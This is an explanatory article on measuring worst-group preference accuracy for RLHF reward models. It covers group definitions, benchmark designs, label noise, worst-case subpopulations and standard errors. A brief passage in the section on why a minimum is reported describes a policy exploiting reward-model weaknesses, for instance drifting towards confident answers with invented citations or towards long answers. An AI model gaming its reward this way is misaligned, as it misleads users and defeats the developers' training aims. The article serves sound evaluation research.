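# Measuring Worst-Group Preference Accuracy for Reward Models

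## What worst-group preference accuracy is

Worst-group preference accuracy is a reward model's accuracy on the group of test examples where it does worst, such as those about one topic or from one population of users. A reward model is a neural network, usually adapted from a language model, that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers train it to agree with recorded preferences and then use its scores to train a language model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Before this second step, they often test the reward model's accuracy on pairs of responses, which is how often it gives the better response the higher score. The average over a large test set can be high even when the reward model fails on one topic or misjudges what one population of users wants.

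### Preference accuracy

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. The label that marks $y^+$ as better may come from an ordinary annotator, an expert, another AI system or an automatic check, such as a test that code has to pass.

Reward models usually learn from these pairs through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has an underlying reward $r$, and that the probability of an annotator preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

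$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward. Because the formula uses only the difference in reward, adding ten points to every score for a prompt changes no prediction, and a score of 4.2 means nothing by itself. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its effects in use, and warns against treating the raw score as an absolute quantity.

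Preference accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives a definition that also covers ties. For $n$ pairs,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{1}[r(x_i,y_i^+) > r(x_i,y_i^-)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[r(x_i,y_i^+) = r(x_i,y_i^-)]\right),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Random scoring gives 50%. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, which introduced the benchmark RewardBench, count a pair as a win only if the chosen response scores higher, so a tie earns nothing. The two rules can differ noticeably for a model that gives coarse scores, such as whole numbers from one to ten.

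Accuracy here means agreement with labels, which are sometimes noisy. Lambert and colleagues note that the validation sets from earlier RLHF projects have accuracy ceilings between 60 and 70% because annotators disagree with each other. A score of 65% on a group may therefore be close to the best any model could achieve. "Accuracy" can also refer to a harder task. *RMGAP* (2026) reports both pairwise and best-of-N accuracy. In best-of-N, the preferred response has to outscore every alternative, so one wrong ordering makes the whole item count as wrong. Worst-group accuracy on best-of-N items is therefore not comparable with worst-group accuracy on pairs.

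### Groups, the minimum and two averages

A group is a subset of the test pairs defined by a stated rule. Benchmark authors call groups subsets, domains or categories. The rule can be based on the topic of the prompt, a stylistic difference between the two responses, or the population whose preferences the labels record. Groups that do not overlap and together cover the test set form a partition of it.

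Suppose a partition has $K$ groups, and that the model orders $k_g$ of the $n_g$ pairs in group $g$ correctly. The group's observed accuracy is $\hat{A}_g = k_g/n_g$, and the observed worst-group accuracy is the smallest of these, $\min_g \hat{A}_g$. Two different figures go by the name of average accuracy:

$$\text{over pairs: } \frac{\sum_g k_g}{\sum_g n_g} \qquad\qquad \text{over groups: } \frac{1}{K}\sum_g \hat{A}_g$$

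The average over pairs weights each group by its size, while the average over groups weights all groups equally. An invented test set of 1,000 pairs shows how much the three figures can differ.

| Group | Pairs | Ordered correctly | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 400 | 372 | 93.0% |
| Coding | 300 | 276 | 92.0% |
| Safety | 250 | 225 | 90.0% |
| Law | 50 | 24 | 48.0% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 897 | 89.7% |

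The average over pairs is 89.7%, the average over groups is 80.8%, and the observed worst-group accuracy is 48%, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. The worst group, law, makes up a twentieth of the test set, so it has little effect on the average over pairs. That average would be 92.3% if the model ranked all fifty law pairs correctly and 87.3% if it ranked them all incorrectly.

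Real results can look much like this. RewardBench (Lambert and colleagues) reports that one 7-billion-parameter reward model built on Mistral scored 97.8% on ordinary chat and 50.7% on a section of trick questions and subtly different answers. Its overall score was 76.9, which follows neither formula exactly because RewardBench counts each prompt equally within most sections, counts each subset equally within another, and then combines the sections using separate weights.

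When the groups are people, it also matters how a published "total" was averaged. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different preferences, and trained a single reward model on mixtures of the two. With equal numbers of users from each group, test accuracy was 66.8% for one and 70.4% for the other. At ten to one, accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42% for the minority. The reported total for that mixture was 56.8%, the plain mean of the two groups. Weighting the groups ten to one, like the training data, would have given 68.9% and made the minority's low accuracy harder to suspect from the total.

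### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Test pairs are a sample. Behind each observed accuracy $\hat{A}_g$ stands a true accuracy $A_g$, the accuracy the model would have on unlimited pairs drawn in the same way as the group's test pairs. Taking a minimum then gives rise to three different quantities:

- the true minimum, $\min_g A_g$, which is the true accuracy of the group that really is the worst;
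- the observed minimum, $\min_g \hat{A}_g$, which is the lowest accuracy in the results;
- the true accuracy of the group that happened to score lowest, $A_{\hat{g}}$, where $\hat{g}$ is the group with the smallest $\hat{A}_g$.

A reward model might be tested on two groups of 100 pairs each, with a true accuracy of 70% on medicine and 74% on tax. It gets 73 medicine pairs and 69 tax pairs right, which are ordinary deviations for samples of that size. The observed minimum is 69%, the true minimum is 70%, and the true accuracy on tax, the group that scored lowest, is 74%.

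A developer who mistakes the lowest-scoring group for the worst one will collect more tax data, even though the model is weaker on medicine. If the developer later tests the same model on 5,000 fresh tax pairs, it will score near 74%, and the five-point rise will look like progress even though the model has not changed. The observed minimum is also lower than the true minimum on average, by an amount that depends on the number and size of the groups. The true accuracy of the lowest-scoring group can never be below the true minimum.

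The same confusion arises when developers choose between models. *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness* (2023) criticises the common practice of picking the model with the best worst-group result on validation data, because this practice assumes that the worst validation group resembles the worst group at test time. The paper proposes weighting the errors of several poorly performing groups, so that the choice does not depend on only one of them.

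### Why report a minimum

During RLHF, the language model in training, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the reward model ranks law answers with only chance accuracy, its scores don't help the policy learn which ones are better. If it errs consistently, for instance by favouring confident answers with invented citations, training pushes the policy towards those answers. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found that across nine reward models, the low end of a reward model's category scores tended to predict the quality of the trained language model better than the average did. They suggest that this is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain.

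The effect of a reward model's weakness on the policy depends on whether the group is defined by its prompts or its responses. A weakness confined to law questions mostly harms answers to law questions, because training doesn't change which prompts the policy receives. Training does change the length and style of the policy's answers. If the reward model misjudges long answers, the policy can drift towards long answers on every topic, and a type of response that made up 5% of the test pairs can come to make up most of its output. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) attributes such errors partly to preference data too limited to separate the true reward from wrong alternatives that fit the data equally well.

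There is also a simple mathematical reason. Let $q_g$ be the share of group $g$ in some future stream of pairs, with the shares adding up to 1. Accuracy on that stream is a weighted mean of the true group accuracies, so

$$\sum_g q_g A_g \;\ge\; \min_g A_g .$$

A reward model's accuracy over all pairs depends on the mix of groups, but it can't fall below the true accuracy of the worst group. In the invented example, if law came to make up half the pairs and the other groups kept their relative sizes, accuracy over all pairs would fall from 89.7% to about 70%, taking the observed accuracies as true. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) describes worst-group accuracy as performance under the most extreme mixture, with all the weight on the worst group. This limit holds only if the kind of pairs within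 each group stays the same, and the paper points out that a small group's few examples may not represent it faithfully.

When the groups are populations of people, fairness is also a concern. *PAFO* (2026) observes that a reward model trained on data pooled from all groups tends to learn the majority's preferences, and an average that weights groups by size will then be higher for that model.

### Where the measure comes from

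The measure came to preference data from work on image and text classifiers, especially *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019). They made one of their datasets, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of landbirds over land, so the background predicted the label almost as well as the bird did. This is a spurious correlation, meaning one that holds for most training examples but fails elsewhere. The two bird types and two backgrounds made four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 training images.

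On the Waterbirds test images, a network trained in the standard way reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% in its worst group. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise hair colour and each group was a combination of hair colour and gender, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues had put more of the rare combinations into the Waterbirds test set to measure them accurately, so for the average they weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training data.

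Their remedy was group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which they credit to earlier work by Hu and colleagues (2018) and Oren and colleagues (2019). Standard training minimises the average loss, a numerical penalty for wrong or unsure predictions. Group DRO minimises the largest of the group losses:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell(\theta)],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\ell$ for the loss and $P_g$ for the distribution of examples in group $g$. Sagawa and colleagues kept this true worst-group loss apart from the one computed on the training examples, and their results show why. The standard networks got at least 99.9% of the training examples right even in their worst groups, so group DRO had almost nothing left to improve, and on the celebrity photographs it made no difference to the 41.1%. Only with a strong penalty on large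 parameters, which kept the networks from fitting the training set perfectly, did it raise that figure to 86.7%. Standard training with the same penalty gave 37.8%.

*ProME* (2026) defines worst-group accuracy as the counterpart of this largest group loss, but the group with the largest loss may not have the lowest accuracy. A few very confident errors can give one group the largest loss even when another group has lower accuracy.

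*Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (2023) found that variants of group DRO did better in RLHF than PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) replaced the classifier's loss with the Bradley–Terry loss and minimised its maximum over groups. Their groups could be of people or of topics, such as mathematics and chemistry. Their main experiment on real data used survey questions answered in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 items per country. The most popular answer in a country served as the chosen response and a random other answer as the rejected one. They reported the lowest of the five countries' accuracies, which is an observed worst-group preference accuracy, although the reward in their method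 is implicit in the language model and has no separate network. A later method, *TPO* (2026), also allows for shifts in the prompts and in the preference labels within each group.

### What a measurement has to settle

Reporting worst-group preference accuracy starts with defining the groups, since the same model can have a different minimum over four broad topics than over forty narrow ones. The next step is to decide how many pairs each group needs and how to draw them. Fifty law pairs are enough to suggest a problem but leave the true accuracy quite uncertain. The estimate has to account for the reported group being chosen because it scored lowest, and a confidence bound then shows how low the true minimum could plausibly be. Comparing two reward models takes further care because they may have different worst groups and are usually tested on the same pairs. Last, someone has to decide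 how much average accuracy to give up for a better minimum. Statistics can describe that tradeoff, but the choice depends on what the reward model is for.

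## Choosing and fixing the groups

Benchmark designers determine much of what the worst-group accuracy will be before anyone scores a model, when they choose which pairs to group together, how hard to make them and whose judgement supplies the labels. These choices differ across four reward model benchmarks, and the published scores show how much the worst-group accuracy depends on them.

### Four designs

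Lambert and colleagues divided the 2,985 pairs of RewardBench into 23 subsets and four sections: Chat (358 pairs), Chat Hard (456), Safety (740) and Reasoning (1,431). The subsets range from 28 to 447 pairs and mostly follow the source of the pairs. The smallest subset compares chat responses rated 10 with responses rated 1, and the largest compares human solutions to maths problems with faulty ones from a language model. Six subsets of 164 pairs compare correct and buggy code, each in a different programming language. If the subsets are used as the groups, the worst group could therefore be as specific as Rust code or refusals of offensive requests, whereas using the sections can only identify an area as broad as safety.

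*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses fewer groups. Its six domains are focus (495 prompts), factuality (475), safety (450), mathematics (183), precise instruction following (160) and ties (102). Focus tests whether a response stays on topic, and precise instruction following tests whether it obeys a constraint such as answering without the letter u. In every domain except ties, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the reward model has to score the correct one highest. The paper lists results for 21 of the strongest models. All 21 did worst on precise instruction following, with scores from 35.0% to 66.3%, so for these models the minimum over the six domains is always the score on that domain.

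In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) grouped comparisons by style as well as topic. They took a correct and an incorrect response to each prompt and produced three versions of each: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. They compared each correct version with each incorrect version, making nine comparisons per prompt.

| Chosen response | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed, Markdown |
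|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | normal | hard | hard |
| Detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Detailed, Markdown | easy | easy | normal |

Easy, normal and hard accuracy are each the mean of three cells. In the hard cells, the rejected response has the more elaborate style, so a model that rewards length or formatting will get these comparisons wrong. The prompts also belong to four domains: safety (441), mathematics (529), code (228) and chat. The paper gives 183 chat prompts in its text but 129 in its table of statistics.

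Preference Proxy Evaluations, the benchmark from Frick and colleagues, has overlapping categories. Its human preference set has 16,038 pairs with votes from 6,120 Chatbot Arena users. The categories include hard prompts (5,195), instruction-following prompts (4,583) and maths prompts (2,564), and a difficult algebra question can count as both a hard prompt and a maths prompt. A reward model that fails on such questions loses points in both categories, so two low scores may have one cause. Grouping by language would reduce the overlap, but the groups would be very uneven in size. English has 8,842 pairs and Japanese 321. The paper counts six languages individually, and the remaining 2,400 or so pairs cover at least 115 others, an average of about twenty pairs each.

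### Splitting a group

Splitting a group $g$ into subgroups cannot raise the worst-group accuracy. Like accuracy on any mix of groups, the accuracy of $g$ is a weighted mean of the accuracies of its parts, so it can't be below the lowest of them. If $g$ was the worst group, at least one of its subgroups is therefore as bad or worse. If another group was the worst, it is still there after the split. This holds for both true and observed accuracies. Replacing overlapping categories with non-overlapping pieces, such as hard maths prompts and other maths prompts, cannot raise the minimum either.

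The table shows the size of the effect in Chat Hard. It gives the accuracy (in per cent) of four reward models on the whole section and on its six subsets, as Lambert and colleagues report them. Five of the subsets come from LLMBar, a test set for AI judges. In the four adversarial ones, the worse response is meant to look good, for instance by fluently answering a slightly different prompt.

| Subset | Pairs | ArmoRM-8B | UltraRM-13B | Tulu-2-DPO-13B | Starling-34B |
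|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench Hard | 37 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 70.3 | 91.9 |
| LLMBar Natural | 100 | 93.0 | 85.0 | 75.0 | 91.0 |
| Adversarial: Neighbor | 134 | 67.9 | 48.5 | 71.6 | 31.3 |
| Adversarial: GPTInst | 92 | 77.2 | 43.5 | 25.0 | 39.1 |
| Adversarial: GPTOut | 47 | 66.0 | 53.2 | 51.1 | 76.6 |
| Adversarial: Manual | 46 | 69.6 | 43.5 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Chat Hard as a whole | 456 | 76.8 | 58.6 | 58.3 | 57.2 |

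ArmoRM led the leaderboard in the paper, and Chat Hard was the weakest of the model's four sections. Splitting Chat Hard into subsets lowers ArmoRM's minimum accuracy from 76.8% to 66.0%. The other three models are within 1.4 points of each other on the whole section, but their minima are 43.5%, 25.0% and 31.3%, so the split also reverses the order of the last two. Such results are fragile because the subsets are small. ArmoRM got 31 of the 47 GPTOut pairs right, and one more correct pair would have made Neighbor its worst subset.

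Two partitions of the same comparisons can give different answers about which model is better, even when neither partition is finer than the other. Liu and colleagues report the following scores (in per cent) for a trained reward model and a chat model that can serve as an implicit reward model.

| Model | Average | Worst domain | Worst difficulty level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 | 54.5 (code) | 46.6 (hard) |
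| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 64.8 | 49.6 (code) | 57.5 (easy) |

The average is the same however the comparisons are grouped. Skywork has the higher minimum if the groups are domains, and SOLAR does if they are difficulty levels. SOLAR did worst where the better response was also the more elaborate one, which suggests a bias towards plain answers. Crossing domains with difficulty levels makes twelve groups, and Skywork's minimum then drops to 28.4% or lower, since that was its accuracy on the hard maths comparisons.

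If groups are split until each contains a single pair, any model that makes even one mistake has an observed minimum accuracy of zero. Long before that point, the standard errors become large and the lowest score is biased further downwards. It is sensible to stop splitting when a finer result would not change anyone's decisions. For example, separate groups for C++ and Go add little if a developer would collect more code data either way.

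### Scores on different scales

Taking the minimum over groups makes sense only if their scores are comparable. The most obvious obstacle is that chance level depends on the number of responses per prompt. Random scoring gets 50% on pairs and 25% on the four-response prompts of RewardBench 2, so an accuracy of 45% is below chance for pairs but well above it for four responses. Rescaling accuracy $A$ to $(A-c)/(1-c)$, where $c$ is the chance level, puts random scoring at 0 and perfect scoring at 1 in both formats.

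Rescaling aligns only those two points. If a model ranks the correct response above an incorrect one with probability $p$, averaged over the three incorrect responses, it ranks the correct response above all three with a probability between $3p-2$ (or 0, if $3p-2$ is negative) and $p$. The lower limit applies if no two of the three possible errors ever occur together, and the upper limit if all three always do. A pairwise accuracy of 90% can therefore correspond to an accuracy anywhere from 70% to 90% on four responses. Anyone who has the scores of the individual responses can avoid the problem by computing pairwise accuracy for every group.

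The worst-group minimum can't include the Ties domain of RewardBench 2. Prompts in this domain have several correct answers, as in "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the score depends on whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one. With seven correct answers and three incorrect ones, a random ordering has a 1 in 120 chance of achieving this. The other part depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. The resulting score is useful, but it isn't an accuracy and belongs in a separate column.

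Designers also choose how difficult each group is. MT Bench Hard pairs responses rated 7 or 8 with responses rated 5 or 6, a much smaller difference than 10 against 1. For their factuality domain, Malik and colleagues compared errors that language models made on their own with errors they were instructed to make. The unprompted errors were harder for reward models to detect, so the domain's score depends partly on its mix of the two. Precise instruction following may be the worst group for all 21 models only because it has the hardest items.

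Frick and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling the scores in each category to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the reward models, then taking the low end of each model's scores. They found that this low end predicts the quality of the trained language model. It reflects the category where a reward model scores worst relative to the other models, which may not be the one where its accuracy is lowest. A relative score also hides any weakness that all the models share.

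### Wrong labels

A group can also come out worst because its labels are bad. Suppose a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, independently of the model's own mistakes, and let $a$ be the true accuracy the model would have if every label were correct. The model agrees with a recorded label when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy tends towards

$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e .$$

With $a = 0.90$ and $e = 0.10$, this is $0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$. If the same model has a true accuracy of 0.84 on a second group with clean labels, the first group looks like the worst one even though the model is six points better on it. More test pairs from the same source won't help, because their labels will be wrong just as often. If we know $e$, we can recover the true accuracy with $a = (m-e)/(1-2e)$. Estimating $e$ means having experts relabel a random sample of each group.

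The correction fails if the model and the annotators make the same mistakes. A reward model that shares the annotators' bias toward long answers will match many of their wrong labels. In the example, measured accuracy could range from 80%, if every wrong label falls on a pair the model ordered correctly, to 100%, if every one falls on a pair it ordered incorrectly.

It is unclear how many labels are wrong in practice. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that RewardBench's designers labelled some chat pairs by taking two language models with very different win rates on another benchmark and marking the stronger model's response as chosen. They checked the ranking by hand but had no separate criteria for content. In one pair that the audit identified as mislabelled, the chosen response to a simple correction task adds a ten-item list and new errors. In *A Systematic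 Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), by contrast, three annotators each relabelled 50 RewardBench items from among those that ten strong models most often got wrong, and their majority vote matched the original label for 98%. Both findings can be right. Strong models make few errors in the Chat section, so the 50 items probably came mostly from other parts of the benchmark.

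Groups that consist of known failures need the most care because they concentrate wrong labels. If 2% of a test set's labels are wrong and a model's true accuracy is 95%, the model disagrees with the label on about 6.8% of the pairs: 4.9% where only the model is wrong and 1.9% where only the label is wrong. A "hard" group made up of these disagreements would therefore have 28% wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) studies this effect in image benchmarks and also shows the limits of automated checking. Two automated judges together found about two thirds of the wrong labels in one part of ImageNet-Hard but almost none in ImageNet-A.

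*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), an earlier study of ten datasets, found that removing the label errors from a test set left the ranking of models unchanged. On the mislabelled examples alone, correcting the labels changed the ranking drastically, and smaller models tended to outrank larger ones. A few bad labels can have little effect on the average over a large test set, but the group with the lowest accuracy may be the one that contains them.

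### Prompts, styles and people

Groups of prompts are the simplest kind. Anyone can assign a prompt to a group such as law or coding before seeing a response, and the same rule for assigning prompts works on those that a policy receives in training.

Groups based on style depend on the responses, and sometimes on the label too. In RM-Bench, a comparison is hard if the *rejected* response is the more elaborate one, so identifying hard comparisons requires knowing which response is better. This is deliberate, because a model that always prefers the more elaborate response gets 100% on easy comparisons and 0% on hard ones, and the minimum exposes the bias. Combining all comparisons with different styles into one group would give that model 50% and hide the bias. Skywork-Reward, which scores 89.0% on easy comparisons and 46.6% on hard ones, would score 67.8% on the combined group.

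When the groups consist of people, their labels can conflict. Suppose two populations label the same pairs and disagree on a share $d$ of them. A reward model that doesn't take the population as input can match only one population's label on each disputed pair. Its two accuracies therefore sum to at most $2-d$, and the lower one can't exceed $1-d/2$. If the populations disagree on 30% of the pairs, no such model can score above 85% with both.

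A benchmark can have labels based on individual users' preferences and still be unable to measure accuracy for groups of people. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which the chosen response meets one user's stated criteria and the rejected one avoids them. Human annotators rated both highly for general quality, but on the user's criteria the chosen responses averaged above 4.8 out of 5 and the rejected ones below 1.5. The published group scores are by topic. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 72.4% on arts and entertainment (767 pairs), 75.9% on lifestyle (989) and 75.5% on society (1,074). Since the data include only one query per user, accuracy for an individual could only be 0% or 100%. Finding out which people the model serves worst would require several pairs per person or a way of combining people into populations.

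### Agreement with a population and equal reward

Audits of fairness between populations don't all measure accuracy. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, tested for demographic parity, which requires the mean reward to be about the same for every group. For groups $G$ and $G'$ with equally good responses, the condition is

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{G}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{G'}[r(x,y)]\,\right| \le \varepsilon .$$

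Their groups were researchers in eight fields, such as physics, economics and quantitative biology. For each field they took 2,000 papers from a preprint archive, turned each paper's title into a prompt asking for an abstract, and used the real abstract as the response. All eight reward models tested gave significantly different mean rewards across the fields. In every model, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields differed significantly.

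This doesn't show that any of the models has low preference accuracy for economists. The test has no rejected responses, and adding a constant to every score on physics prompts would change the mean for physics but none of the rankings. A reward model could therefore fail the parity test despite perfect accuracy for all eight fields, or pass it while ranking responses at random. The size of the gap is also hard to interpret. Song and colleagues divided the largest difference between fields by each model's overall mean reward, and obtained values from 9.8% to 262.9%, and one of −111.5% for a model whose mean was negative. These percentages depend on the zero point of the reward scale, which is arbitrary. Parity does matter if a developer applies one cut-off to everyone's responses, for example to filter training data.

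*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) audits reward models across nine attributes, including age, gender and ethnicity. It separately measures how well the models agree with each user group's preferences and whether they favour responses associated with particular groups. It finds significant disparities between groups. Only the first measurement can be used to calculate worst-group preference accuracy.

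### Whether benchmarks agree

Benchmarks with different groups can rank the same methods in very different orders, which suggests that worst-group scores don't measure a general kind of robustness. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods of training classifiers. Results on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on mismatched backgrounds, were negatively correlated with results on NICO++, another image benchmark, and the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++. Scores varied by similar amounts on both benchmarks, so the disagreement didn't arise because one had become too easy to separate the methods.

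Bell and colleagues proposed three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- Standard training should produce unequal group accuracies. Otherwise there is no real worst group.
- Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- The benchmark should agree most with benchmarks that pose a similar problem.

For the last criterion they needed a measure of how much a spurious correlation adds to a task's difficulty. They trained one model in the standard way and another with each example weighted inversely to the size of its group. They then compared the probabilities that the two models assign to the correct labels in the worst test group:

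$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{standard model})}.$$

A high $K$ means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. A valid benchmark's agreement with other benchmarks should weaken as their values of $K$ get further from its own.

ImageNetBG, which varies the backgrounds of photographs, failed all three criteria. Its group accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.65 points under standard training, compared with 12.65 for Waterbirds. MultiNLI, a language benchmark created for another purpose, met the first two criteria but failed the third. Waterbirds and a copy of it that Bell and colleagues made with urban and rural backgrounds both did well on the third. When they chose the training method with the best average over only the valid benchmarks, it did better on six of nine test datasets than the method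 with the best average over all benchmarks, though the gains were mostly small.

The first two criteria carry over directly to preference data. A designer can check whether ordinary reward models have unequal group accuracies and whether the lowest group accuracy differs between models. The third carries over less well. $K$ can be computed from Bradley–Terry probabilities, but it also requires training data with the same group labels, and the four benchmarks described above are test sets. $K$ also concerns spurious correlations, which may explain a low score on RM-Bench's hard comparisons. But a low score in mathematics may mean that the model can't follow the argument, and a low score for a population may come from conflicting preferences.

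Reward model benchmarks seem to agree on averages. Malik and colleagues scored 17 reward models on RewardBench 2 and four other tests and found correlations of 0.89 to 0.98. Much of this agreement comes from three very weak models that they had trained on reversed preferences. Without those three, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and the human preference set of Preference Proxy Evaluations falls from 0.89 to about 0.46, calculated from the scores in the paper. Even the higher figure would not be evidence that the benchmarks agree on worst-group accuracy, because their groups are so different.

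### Worst-case subpopulations

Instead of naming groups, an evaluator can ask how badly the model does on *any* subpopulation above a certain size. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, developed this measure for prediction models in general. The evaluator chooses attributes $Z$, such as the topic, the language and the difference in length between two responses, and a minimum share $\alpha$ of the data. For preference pairs, let $\mu(Z)$ be the model's true error rate on pairs with attributes $Z$. The worst-case error is the highest mean of $\mu(Z)$ over all subpopulations that make up at least $\alpha$ of the whole:

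$$W_\alpha = \inf_{\eta}\left\{\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\mu(Z)-\eta,\,0)\big]+\eta\right\}.$$

The formula's value, $W_\alpha$, is the mean error over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data, so the worst-case accuracy is $1-W_\alpha$. The best $\eta$ is the error rate at the boundary between that fraction and the rest of the data.

In the invented test set from the previous section, law had 5% of the pairs and an error rate of 52%, and safety had 25% and an error rate of 10%. If these are the true rates and $Z$ is the topic, the worst 5% of the data is law, with 48% accuracy. The worst 20% is all of law plus some of safety, with an error rate of $(5 \times 52 + 15 \times 10)/20 = 20.5\%$, or 79.5% accuracy. At $\alpha = 100\%$, the result is the average accuracy over all pairs, 89.7%. The calculation can also start from the lowest acceptable accuracy. If that is 80%, every subpopulation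 that makes up at least 21% of the data meets it.

The result still depends on the choice of $Z$. If $Z$ identifies every pair and its label, the worst subpopulation consists of the model's mistakes, and the evaluator learns little beyond the overall error rate. If $Z$ is only the topic, the measure cannot detect differences within a topic.

With many or continuous attributes, $\mu(Z)$ has to be estimated, because each pair shows only whether the model was right or wrong. Li and colleagues do this in four steps:

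1. Set aside one part of the test data. On the rest, fit a model that predicts the reward model's errors from $Z$.
2. On the part set aside, average the predicted error rates over the worst $\alpha$ of the pairs.
3. Correct this figure by adding the mean difference between actual and predicted errors on those pairs.
4. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

With the correction in the third step, the estimate's error shrinks at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ pairs, even if the fitted error model converges more slowly. A small $\alpha$ makes the estimate less precise because the correction relies on fewer pairs, about 149 of RewardBench's 2,985 when $\alpha = 5\%$. As $\alpha$ decreases, the standard error grows roughly as $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, and the paper's finite-sample guarantees weaken faster, as $1/\alpha$.

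An evaluator can set $\alpha$ from the size of the smallest group that has to be protected. In an example on drug dosage, Li and colleagues use 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. The result then covers every subpopulation of that size that $Z$ can describe, including combinations nobody named in advance. Named groups are easier to act on because a developer can, for example, collect more law pairs. A report can include both kinds of result.

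### What to write down before scoring

Someone who has seen the scores can raise the minimum by merging the worst group with a better one, or lower a rival's by splitting. The person running the evaluation should therefore record the following before scoring any model:

- The rule that assigns each pair to a group, in enough detail for someone else to apply it, and whether groups may overlap.
- The number of pairs in each group, counted from the data file. RM-Bench's two figures for chat show why a description of the dataset is not enough.
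- The smallest group that may count towards the minimum, and what happens to smaller ones. Merging them under a fixed rule is better than dropping them, which would hide the people or topics with the least data.
- The scoring rule, including equal scores, and the chance level of each group. Groups with a different rule stay out of the minimum.
- The source of the labels, the estimated error rate in each group and any correction for it.
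- The attributes $Z$ and the share $\alpha$, if the report will include a worst-case subpopulation.

Errors on the test set may later suggest a group that nobody planned, such as questions about tenancy law. The evaluator can then write a rule that defines the group and measure the reward model's accuracy on fresh pairs from it.

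## How precisely one group's accuracy can be known

Once the groups are fixed, each group's observed accuracy is an estimate of its true accuracy, with uncertainty that depends on how many pairs the group has and how independent those pairs are. This uncertainty is simplest to assess for a group chosen before anyone saw the scores, such as legal questions chosen because a product will answer them.

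### The binomial standard error

Let $X_i$ be 1 if the reward model orders pair $i$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. For a random pair from the group, $X_i = 1$ has probability $A$, the true accuracy. Since $X_i^2 = X_i$, the variance of $X_i$ is $A - A^2 = A(1-A)$. The variances of independent pairs add up, so the number of correct pairs out of $n$ has variance $nA(1-A)$. Dividing the count by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, and the square root of the result is the standard error of the observed accuracy:

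$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}} .$$

Evaluators don't know $A$, so they use the observed accuracy $\hat{A}$ instead. The table gives the standard error in percentage points for four group sizes. The first two are subsets of RewardBench and the last two are domains of RewardBench 2, where each item is a prompt with four responses. The formula works for any items that are scored as either right or wrong.

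| Items | Accuracy 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 9.4 | 8.7 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| 46 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| 160 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 495 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many pairs.

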